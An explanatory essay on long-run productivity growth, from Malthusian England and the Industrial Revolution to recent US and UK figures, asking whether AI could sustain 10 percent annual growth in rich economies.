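# Productivity growth over the long run, and whether 10 percent a year could be sustained

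## What would growth of 10 percent a year mean?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. In the richest economies, output per person has risen fairly steadily since 1900, by about 2 percent a year, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Some poorer countries have grown much faster for a few decades by adopting technology that richer ones already had.

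The idea that the richest countries could grow by 10 percent a year comes mostly from people who work on artificial intelligence. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite a figure of 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30 percent a year and beyond in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because it would need five separate assumptions to hold at once. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

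### Output and productivity

Output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Only final goods are included, so the flour in a loaf is counted once, as part of the bread. Growth figures normally refer to real output, which is adjusted for inflation. If total spending rises by 5 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, real output has grown by about 2 percent. World product is the total output of all countries.

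Output per person is total output divided by the population. It is the usual rough measure of living standards, though an average doesn't show who gets what. Labour productivity is output divided by the hours people work. The two tend to move together over long periods, but they can diverge. If everyone worked half the hours and machines made up the difference, labour productivity would double while output per person stayed the same.

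Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour, capital (such as machines, buildings and software) and land do not explain. A factory that makes 3 percent more with the same staff and equipment has raised its TFP by 3 percent. Better technology is the obvious cause, but CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a textbook unit, also includes the quality of management, competition between firms and public infrastructure. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the part of output that the inputs explain.

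### Growth accounting

The subtraction uses an identity:

> output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The capital share and the labour share are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. We can see why they serve as weights by writing output as Y = A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. One more unit of capital raises output by its marginal product, MPK, so 1 percent more capital raises output by MPK × K / Y percent. In a competitive market each unit of capital earns its marginal product, so the owners of capital receive MPK × K in total, and MPK × K / Y is their share of income. Labour's weight is its share of income for the same reason. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, the two weights add up to one.

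Real markets are not perfectly competitive, and the OECD describes the assumption that the weights equal income shares as the strongest in the framework. A firm with monopoly power, for example, earns profits that do not reflect what its machines add to output.

Suppose the capital share is 0.4, which CORE Econ gives as a typical estimate, and TFP grows by 1 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. Output then grows by 1 + (0.4 × 3) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.8 percent a year. Subtracting the 1 percent growth of labour gives growth in output per worker of 1.8 percent, of which 1 percentage point comes from TFP and 0.8 from the increase in capital per worker.

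Actual figures for the United States are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), reports that output in private business outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input rose by 2.7 percent. Labour input rose by 1.1 percent, which reflects both more hours worked and a shift towards more productive kinds of worker. Together the inputs account for 1.7 points of the growth in output, and TFP accounts for the other 0.8 (the figures are rounded). Output per hour rose by 2.2 percent.

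Output can grow fast without fast growth of TFP, at least for a while. CORE Econ estimates that between 1960 and 2019 output grew by 5.9 percent a year in China and 3.0 percent in the United States, yet TFP growth was almost the same, at 1.3 percent in China and 1.2 percent in the United States. Most of the gap in output growth came from capital, which grew by 8.9 percent a year in China and 2.7 percent in the United States. These figures divide growth among its components but don't show what caused it. Better technology, for example, makes new machines worth buying, and the resulting investment is counted under capital.

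Increasing capital faster than output also runs into diminishing returns, since each additional machine adds less when nobody is free to run it. A useful benchmark is therefore an economy in which capital grows as fast as output. In that case, the identity implies that growth of output per worker equals TFP growth divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 0.6, TFP would have to grow by 6 percent a year for output per worker to grow by 10 percent. American TFP grew by 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. But the labour share can change, and if machines took over so much work that it fell to 0.2, TFP growth of 2 percent a year would be enough.

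### What compounding does

Each year's growth builds on the last, so an economy that grows at an annual rate g is (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size after n years. At low rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 10 years | After 15 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 3,466 years | 1.002 | 1.003 | 1.02 |
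| 0.2% | 347 years | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 | 1.35 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.63 | 2.08 | 132 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 | 4.18 | 13,800 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.05 | 8.14 | 1.17 million |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 51.2 | 248 billion |

An economy growing 10 percent a year would be 2.6 times its original size after a decade, compared with 1.2 times at 2 percent. After a century, it would be about 1,900 times as large as it would have been at 2 percent. American output is now a little over 30 trillion dollars a year, or roughly 90,000 dollars per person. A century of 2 percent growth would raise output per person to about 650,000 dollars in today's prices. A century of 10 percent growth would raise it to about 1.2 billion dollars, though it is hard to say what a price index would be measuring by then.

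At 10 percent growth a year, people who have children at 30 could expect those children to become 17 times richer than they are, compared with 1.8 times at the familiar 2 percent. The economist and columnist Harford (2025) makes this comparison for higher and lower rates in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* He puts the multiple at about eight for 7 percent growth and about 500 for 20 percent. The figure for 20 percent assumes three doublings a decade; exact compounding over 30 years gives about 240.

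We can also picture a growth rate by asking how quickly familiar changes would have happened at that pace. Davidson's shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) does this for growth of 30 percent a year in world product, which is ten times the recent pace and which he calls explosive growth. Electrification took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken four. Growth of 10 percent is five times the usual rate in a frontier economy (one that already uses the best known technology). At five times the speed, electrification, with its new wiring, factory layouts and appliances, would have taken about 14 years.

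Given this arithmetic, Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and only then converting that estimate into a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a great deal, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as at the start. They suspect that most people who start with the level will arrive at a much lower growth rate than people who guess the rate directly.

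Growth is unlikely to jump overnight, and the annual rate needed to reach a given level of output also depends on when growth speeds up. Suppose output is to double in 15 years but grows by only 2 percent in each of the first five. It must then grow by about 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten. A late acceleration can therefore produce high annual growth rates even if the final level of output is not extraordinary.

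Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) presents a set of scenarios for the United States. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, yet output in 2030 is only 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Four full years of growth at 15 percent, compared with 2 percent without AI, would have made output about 62 percent higher. The difference is smaller in the scenario because growth reaches 15 percent only towards the end of the period and has little time to compound.

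Working out the level of output that a growth rate implies helps guard against careless forecasts, but it can't show that a forecast is wrong, because our intuitions about levels come from experience of slow growth. A farmer in 1700 guessing how rich his descendants would be in three centuries would surely have guessed far too low. Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out growth of 10 percent or more, and they expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly. Their doubts are about how fast those capabilities will translate into output.

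### Ten percent of what, where and for how long

Forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting different things. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, gathers more than a dozen predictions, some about TFP and others about labour productivity, GDP or world product. One OECD forecast in the collection is that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, or equivalently 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The second range is higher because higher TFP also draws in more capital, as in the benchmark above. By the same formula, TFP growth of 10 percent a year would raise output per worker by almost 17 percent a year.

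Population change also makes growth in output per person differ from growth in total output. If a country's output grows by 10 percent and its population by 3 percent, output per person grows by a little under 7 percent. If the population shrinks, output per person grows faster than total output.

What 10 percent growth would mean also depends on where it happens. One country can grow by copying others, but the world as a whole cannot. Davidson notes that many economists split the growth of world product into three parts: growth of output per person at the frontier, catch-up growth in poorer countries, and population growth. World growth of 10 percent could in principle come largely from poor countries catching up, with little change at the frontier. A national average can also hide large differences between regions. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are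 near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei spoke of growth of 10 to 20 percent a year but worried that it might be 50 percent in and around Silicon Valley and hardly faster than now elsewhere. If a region with a tenth of a country's output grew by 50 percent while the rest grew by 2 percent, the national figure for that year would be 6.8 percent, which is far from the growth rate in either part of the country.

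The period a growth figure covers causes the most confusion. Harford mentions an estimate by the investment manager ARK Invest that real growth of 7 percent a year is plausible. Cunningham records a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise world output by a total of 7 percent over ten years. At 7 percent a year, output would almost double in that time. A forecast may also leave the period unclear. Moll and Imas quote an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advises people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and they read this as growth of 100 percent a year. But the quoted words could also mean two doublings spread over the decade, which would need only 15 percent a year.

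A single year of high growth may also just be a rebound from a recession. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a wager between Moll and several others on whether American growth will reach 15 percent in a year, accounts for this by measuring real output per person against its previous peak. It also counts only humans as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

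The claim that matters most for living standards, and is hardest to satisfy, is that output per person in frontier economies could grow by about 10 percent a year for decades. From here on, "10 percent" without qualification means this kind of growth, which excludes recoveries from slumps and growth through copying. Direct evidence on the claim is scarce, because output per person in these economies has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for as long as good statistics exist.

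Much of the older evidence concerns total output instead. The table of doubling times in Situational Awareness, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, goes back two million years and describes the whole world economy. World output equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can double because incomes double or because twice as many people live at the old income. For most of history, it grew mainly because the population grew.

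## How fast did productivity grow before industry?

Until about 1600, world productivity probably grew by a few percent per century. Nobody measured it at the time, so economists infer it mainly from population size. They reason that in a farming economy better technology led to more people, with little lasting gain in income per person. English wage and population records, which go back to the thirteenth century, suggest that productivity in England did not grow until about 1600 and then grew by about 2 percent per decade.

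### The Malthusian economy

Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who described its logic in 1798. The logic depends on the amount of land being fixed. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) gives the example of a peasant with fifty acres. Working alone, he does best to keep cattle or sheep and let them fend for themselves. With a second worker, he can keep milk cows. With a few more, the farm can plough and sow, and with even more, the family can grow vegetables and hoe the weeds by hand. Each extra worker raises the farm's output, but by less than the one before, so average output per person falls.

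Population in turn depends on income. When people are better off, fewer die, and in some versions of the model more are born. At one level of income, births equal deaths. Above that level, the population grows, each person has less land to work with, and income falls. Below it, the population shrinks and income recovers.

Clark calls the balancing level the subsistence income, though it can be well above starvation. Two pounds of wheat a day would keep a labourer fit for work, but English farm labourers earned the equivalent of nine pounds of wheat a day in 1650 and eighteen in 1400, and the population was stable at both dates. The balancing level depends on whatever affects births and deaths, such as disease and marriage customs.

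Suppose someone invents a better plough. Output per person rises, fewer people die and the population grows. Income then gradually falls until births equal deaths again. The lasting effect is a larger population with the old income. A plague makes the survivors richer because it leaves more land for each of them.

Clark concludes that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. He estimates that women over that period had an average of 2.005 children who survived to adulthood, so births and deaths must have nearly balanced.

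### Reading technology from population

If income per person always returns to the same level, population growth reveals how fast technology improved. Take the growth accounting identity from the previous section, put land in place of capital, and assume that the number of workers rises in line with population. If α is land's weight in production (the percentage by which output rises when land increases by 1 percent), then

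> output growth = technology growth + (α × land growth) + ((1 − α) × population growth)

Land growth is zero. Subtracting population growth from both sides gives

> growth of income per person = technology growth − (α × population growth)

and if income per person is constant,

> technology growth = α × population growth.

With a weight of one half, a 1 percent improvement in technology (TFP) can support 2 percent more people at the old income.

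The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong estimates that the world's population grew from about 5 million people 10,000 years ago to 500 million around 1600. That hundredfold increase over 9,600 years works out to 0.048 percent a year, or 4.9 percent per century. DeLong (2026), in *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, counts half the population growth rate toward the growth of technology, which gives about 2.4 percent per century. An economy growing at 2 percent a year grows that much in 14 months, and one growing at 10 percent does so in three months.

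The weight of one half has no firm basis, as DeLong admits. Clark uses a quarter, because land rents made up about 24 percent of English income from 1200 to 1800. Using his weight would lower the estimate to 1.2 percent per century. A weight of 0.7, which is roughly how strongly English wages responded to the Black Death, would raise it to 3.4 percent.

DeLong's own figures allow for changes in income per person too. He guesses that technology grew by less than 3 percent per century before the year 800, by 8 percent per century from 800 to 1600, and by 20 percent per century from 1600 to 1775. He gives a finer breakdown in *The False Calm Before Steam*, where he measures technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. Converted from annual rates, his guesses there are:

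| Period | Growth of technology per century |
|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BC | 0.5% |
| 3000–1000 BC | 3% |
| 1000 BC–AD 150 | 6% |
| AD 150–800 | 0.7% |
| 800–1500 | 6% |
| 1500–1770 | 19% |

Growth has sped up over the long run, which the economist Michael Kremer attributes to more people producing more ideas. But it has done so very unevenly, and in DeLong's figures technology roughly doubled between 1000 BC and AD 150 and then hardly improved for 650 years.

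### England from 1250 to 1800

Population alone can't show whether income was constant. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses both population and wages to estimate England's productivity decade by decade. It finds no growth before 1600 and growth of about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800.

Their wage series is the daily pay of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. Their population figures after 1540 come from a reconstruction by the historian E. A. Wrigley and colleagues. For earlier years they use trends that Clark estimated from the records of individual villages and manors.

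The method, which Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) set out in the working-paper version, begins with the labour demand curve. This shows the wage that employers will pay at each number of workers. With land fixed, an extra worker adds less when there are already many, so the curve slopes down. In its simplest form it is

> log wage = constant + log productivity − (α × log number of workers)

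As long as productivity stays the same, changes in population move the economy along a single curve relating wages to population. A rise in productivity shifts the whole curve, so employers can pay a higher wage at any given population. Anyone who knows wages, population and the slope α can therefore calculate productivity.

The slope is hard to estimate because wages and population affect each other and better technology can raise both, so a simple correlation between them would be misleading. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gives a slope of 0.70, which means that losing a third of the workers would raise wages by about a third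 if productivity did not change.

Much of the result is visible without statistics. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the English population and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, employers could have paid the same number of people more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which had not happened before.

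The simplest version of the model gives productivity growth of 4 percent per decade from 1600 to 1810. The estimate falls to 3 percent when the model includes capital, because more buildings, tools and livestock explain some of the rise in wages. It falls to 2 percent when the model also allows land to matter less after 1760, as coal began to replace energy from crops, animals and wood. The 95 percent range for that estimate is 1 to 4 percent. If people also worked more days each year, as some historians believe, the estimate rises to 3 percent.

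At 2 percent per decade, productivity rises by about half in two centuries. In the model, the most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but the timing is uncertain. In the simple version, the probability that growth began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is 73 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore doubt that the stronger Parliament and more secure property rights that followed the revolution can explain why growth began. They suggest looking at earlier changes, such as the sale of monastery lands, printing and overseas trade.

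The estimate of zero growth before 1600 has a 95 percent range of roughly −1 to +1 percent per decade. That range includes DeLong's guess for the medieval world of 8 percent per century, or about 0.8 percent per decade. The English evidence therefore rules out anything like modern growth in the Middle Ages, but is consistent with either slow progress or none.

The method also assumes that employers competed for workers and paid them what they added to output. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, asks whether this assumption is anachronistic for an economy that had recently had serfs. If employers always underpaid workers by the same proportion, the estimates of growth would not change. But if workers gradually became freer to bargain, the method would count the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because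 they worked more voluntarily than peasants tied to a manor, and they argue that a slow change would cause only a small error.

### Why other estimates for England differ

In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, Clark (2010) found surprisingly high efficiency in medieval England. In an extended version of his series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

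Clark calculates productivity from what the inputs earn. If wages, land rents and the return on capital all rise faster than prices, the same inputs must be producing more. He measures productivity growth as the average growth of these earnings after inflation, weighted by each input's share of income. When a plague makes workers scarce and land plentiful, wages should rise and rents fall, and the two changes should roughly cancel out in the average.

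The answer therefore depends heavily on rents, and medieval rents are hard to measure because the terms between lords and tenants were complicated. Clark's 2010 rent series falls by 32 percent between 1250 and 1500, but his revised 2016 series rises by 45 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues use no rent data before 1760 and instead infer the rents with their model.

The weights differ as well. Clark calculates income shares by assuming that, throughout the period, 34 percent of the population worked and did so 300 days a year. He gives land a much smaller weight than the 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate once they include capital. Clark's 2010 series also contains a calculation error that makes productivity appear to drop by about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. His 2016 correction narrows the gap between the two estimates but does not close it.

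The newer estimate is easier to believe. Wages and population are among the best-measured series for the period, and Clark himself wrote that only measurement error could explain the swings in his productivity series. The economic historian Robert Allen, using a different method, found that productivity in English farming was 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark also concluded from his work on wages, in *The long march of history* (2006), that medieval technology was static.

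By contrast, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) find in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* that English output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. In an earlier paper, *English Economic Growth*, they put growth over those years at 0.20 percent a year. They estimate national output by adding up its parts. For grain, they multiply the area sown with each crop by its yield, and they make similar calculations for livestock, industry and services.

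Part of the difference arises because the two teams measure different things. Output per person can rise without better technology when half the population dies and the survivors share the land. Growth in the series was strongest during the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century, and a Malthusian model with constant technology would predict the first of these bursts. Broadberry (2024), in *The Size of the Medieval Economy*, shows that wheat yields drifted downwards from about 1300 to the mid-fifteenth century, so better harvests did not cause the growth during the Black Death.

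But the output and wage estimates conflict after about 1450, when the population began to recover. In Broadberry's figures, output per person stayed higher, whereas real wages fell back to their old level. A longer working year would explain some of this difference, because yearly incomes can hold up while daily wages fall. It can't explain all of it, since by the early seventeenth century people were working about as many days as they had before the plague.

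The growth estimate then depends heavily on how rich England was at the start. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that it had 12.75 million acres of arable land in 1290. Clark thinks the area was far larger, which would make medieval output higher and later growth smaller. Broadberry replies that Clark's figure exceeds the area ploughed in 1871 by more than 4 million acres. Farming that much land would have required another 330,000 working animals, and their pasture would have had to be taken from the sheep that supplied England's wool exports.

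### Flowerings such as Rome and Song China

Some societies became much richer than their neighbours long before 1600. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls these periods efflorescences. The usual examples are ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age. According to Steinsson, such episodes typically lasted a few hundred years before living standards fell back to their earlier level. Critics of the Malthusian model have often cited them, because under that model population growth should have erased the gains.

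Population responded slowly to income in preindustrial England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to make up half its losses.

Steady technological progress can also keep income above its old level for as long as the progress lasts. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent per decade and land has a weight of about one half. The population must then grow by about 6 percent per decade to hold income constant. By the upper estimate, it will grow that fast only if income is double its old level, so income settles there. With productivity growth of 6 percent per decade, income would settle at four times the old level. When progress stops, the population keeps growing for a time and income gradually sinks back.

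These numbers come from English data, and nobody has comparable wage and population series for Rome or Song China. They do show that a golden age could have happened with productivity growth of only 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year. They also show that population growth can be a poor guide to technology growth over one or two centuries, although temporary changes in income hardly affect the estimate over several thousand years.

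### How much of this is guesswork?

Few people have tried to estimate world output before 1800. What We Owe the Future's review of long-run datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), found only two attempts that came close to best practice, one by DeLong and one by the economist Angus Maddison.

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplies Kremer's population figures by an estimate of income per person. There is no direct evidence on world income for most of the period, so he infers it from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per person, in 1990 prices. DeLong assumes that the same relationship held earlier and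 uses it to estimate income. This assumption is a version of the Malthusian model, so his series can't be used to test that model.

In this series, world output grew from 18.5 billion dollars in the year 1 to 58.7 billion in 1500, about 0.08 percent a year. In his preferred figures, DeLong also makes growth since 1800 almost four times larger than in conventional estimates, to account for the new kinds of goods people can now buy. Without this adjustment, output in the year 1 would be 68.7 billion dollars. The adjustment lowers every figure before 1800 by about the same proportion, so it does not affect growth rates in that period, but it makes later growth look much faster.

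The population figures behind these estimates are also unreliable. Many come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases, and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet gives population figures back to 400 BC. More than a third of countries have the same growth rate between the years 1 and 1000.

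Some of the reasoning is circular. McEvedy and Jones preferred their figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted a smooth exponential curve, so a researcher who finds such a curve in the data may only be rediscovering their assumption. They also guessed some populations from the kind of economy they believed a country had, which makes those figures poor evidence about that economy. Maddison relied heavily on their atlas for the years before 1500. The world output chart in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* (2026), which begins in the year 1, still draws partly on Maddison's database.

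DeLong noted in 1998 that most long-run population estimates were close together, but that this did not make them correct. The remaining differences can still change the estimate of technology growth. For the year 1, DeLong uses a world population of 170 million and Clark uses 300 million. Assuming constant income and a weight of one half for land, technology would have doubled by 1750 using DeLong's figure and risen by 60 percent using Clark's.

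Over longer spans, the errors matter less. The widest disagreement DeLong found was over the population in 5000 BC, where one estimate was eight times as high as the others. With the usual figure of 5 million people, the same method gives technology growth of 3.6 percent per century from 5000 BC to 1600. With 40 million, it gives 2.0 percent. An economy growing at 2 percent a year makes a century of that progress in one to two years.

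## What did the Industrial Revolution change, and what has happened since?

The Industrial Revolution sped up productivity growth, but growth remained slow by modern standards. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by about 5 percent per decade (roughly half a percent a year) from 1810 to 1860, up from 2 percent per decade in the two centuries before. Growth of around 2 percent a year became normal in the richest economies only after about 1870.

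### A slow take-off

Economists once thought the acceleration was much sharper. The standard figures for British output came from a 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who adjusted estimates of national income in money terms for inflation using an unsuitable price index. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised the growth figures sharply downwards. Broadberry and colleagues later largely confirmed the revision, though their growth rates for the first three decades of the nineteenth century are slightly lower still.

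In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) compares the old and new growth accounts. For 1801 to 1830, the old accounts put annual growth at 2.7 percent for output and 1.3 percent for both labour productivity and TFP. The new accounts put it at 1.6 percent for output, 0.3 percent for labour productivity and 0.2 percent for TFP. Lower output growth explains most of the difference in productivity growth. The new accounts also measure labour by hours worked, whereas the old ones for this period counted workers.

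The famous inventions transformed only a few industries. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by 2,200 percent and iron output by 350 percent, but most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. An older index of industrial production gave cotton and iron about twice the weight they should have had, so it greatly overstated industry's overall growth. Steam power also took a long time to matter. Crafts estimates that it added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

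In a 2014 working paper, however, Crafts reports that Britain was already more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than earlier work had assumed. Output per industrial worker must therefore have grown faster than economists in the 1980s believed, though the estimates for the whole economy hardly changed.

The revised figures for Britain, in percent a year, are:

| Period | Output | Output per hour | TFP |
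|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1924–1937 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 1973–1995 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2007–2016 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

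Output per hour did not grow by 2 percent a year until the 1850s, almost a century after the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution. From 1800 to 1856, TFP growth in these accounts averages about 3 percent per decade. That is at the bottom of the 3 to 8 percent range that Bouscasse and colleagues infer for the early industrial period, mainly from wages and population. Two quite different methods therefore point to a slow take-off.

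### Coal in place of land

Output grew much faster than productivity. More workers and more capital account for some of this, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to land becoming less important.

Before coal, nearly all energy came from land, which grew feed for horses and oxen, food for workers, and firewood. In 1560 these three sources supplied 88 percent of the energy used in England and Wales, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley. To get more energy, people had to find more fields and woods, or work the existing ones harder for a smaller return.

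| Energy used in England and Wales (petajoules) | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| All other sources | 58 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 146 |

Coal supplied half of all energy in 1700, before there were practical steam engines, because people burned it for heat. With the steam engine, people could also use coal for mechanical work, which had previously required muscles, wind or water. By 1850 coal supplied 92 percent of energy, and total energy use was more than ten times its 1700 level.

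Rents show that land became much less important in production. If land's weight had stayed the same, rents would have risen about as fast as total output, but they rose only modestly after 1760, even though the number of workers and the capital stock grew very quickly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer from this that land's weight fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. The weights of labour and capital both rose.

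The effect on growth follows from the accounting identity. With a fixed amount of land,

> growth of output per worker = productivity growth + (capital's weight × growth of capital per worker) − (land's weight × growth of labour)

The last term is the reduction in output per worker from crowding more people onto the same land. British hours worked grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. This would have lowered the growth of output per worker by 0.7 percentage points a year with a land weight of 0.54, or by 0.4 points with a weight of 0.29.

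If land's weight had stayed at 0.54, productivity would have had to grow by 16 percent per decade in the early nineteenth century to explain why wages rose despite population growth. Allowing the weight to fall reduces the estimate to 5 percent. One could object that replacing horses with steam engines is technological progress by any ordinary definition, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the label depends on how detailed a model one uses. But even 16 percent per decade is only about 1.5 percent a year.

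As land became less important to production, the Malthusian pressure of population growth on income also weakened. In the version of the model that allows for changes in the working year, productivity growth of 6 percent per decade could eventually have raised income to four times its old level with land's weight before industrialisation, and to 19 times with its weight in 1860. Then, in the late nineteenth century, higher incomes began to go with fewer births, and population growth stopped eroding the gains.

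### The move to 2 percent a year

As Britain slowed after 1873, the United States overtook it. American TFP growth rose from 0.4 percent a year between 1855 and 1890 to 1.3 percent between 1890 and 1905, and to 1.5 percent between 1905 and 1927. Crafts takes these figures from the economic historians Moses Abramovitz and Paul David.

Growth in output per person was steadier. In Maddison's estimates, output per person in the United States grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.6 percent from 1913 to 1950, 2.5 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 2.0 percent from 1973 to 1998. The second period included both world wars and the Great Depression.

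Growth in American output per hour has varied more. It averaged 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), an article from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Growth was a little under 3 percent until 1973, fell to about half that from 1973 to 1995, and then revived as businesses adopted computers and the internet. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

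| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | a little under 3% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.2% |

The last two rows are official figures for businesses outside farming, from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The recent rate is higher than in the 2010s but close to the average since 1947, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts at 2.1 percent.

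Annual productivity growth was 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025 after the Bureau's November revisions, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Growth from the previous quarter was faster, at an annualised 3.6 percent. The Bureau may yet raise that figure, because the Commerce Department has since increased its estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). But a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend. During 2025, the quarterly rate for all businesses ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 percent.

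In Britain, output per hour barely grew between 2007 and 2016, a slowdown that Crafts calls unprecedented in the country's history. Growth has since resumed. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8 percent above its 2019 average, which works out to about 1.2 percent a year.

### Why has the American trend been so steady?

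In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts American growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In that time, electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, farmers began using synthetic fertiliser, and computers took over most calculation. Each changed how people work, but none moved long-run growth far from 2 percent.

Growth might have fallen without major inventions. A technology contributes most while businesses are adopting it, and its contribution fades once they have found the best uses. New ideas may also take more and more research to find. In that case, the economy needs a regular supply of major inventions to keep growing at the same rate. The ITIF article similarly describes long cycles in which technologies such as electricity emerge, come into full use and are eventually exhausted.

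Later evidence has weakened the best-known example of a gap between technologies. In the 1950s, economists proposed that British growth had stalled around 1900 because steam had little more to contribute and electricity had barely begun to help. Older estimates fitted this explanation, showing TFP growth falling from 0.7 percent a year in 1873–1899 to zero in 1899–1913. Revised estimates show a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, with the more serious slowdown in output per hour coming in the 1870s. Crafts also cites his earlier work with Terence Mills, which found that a declining contribution from steam did not plausibly explain slower growth in the late nineteenth century.

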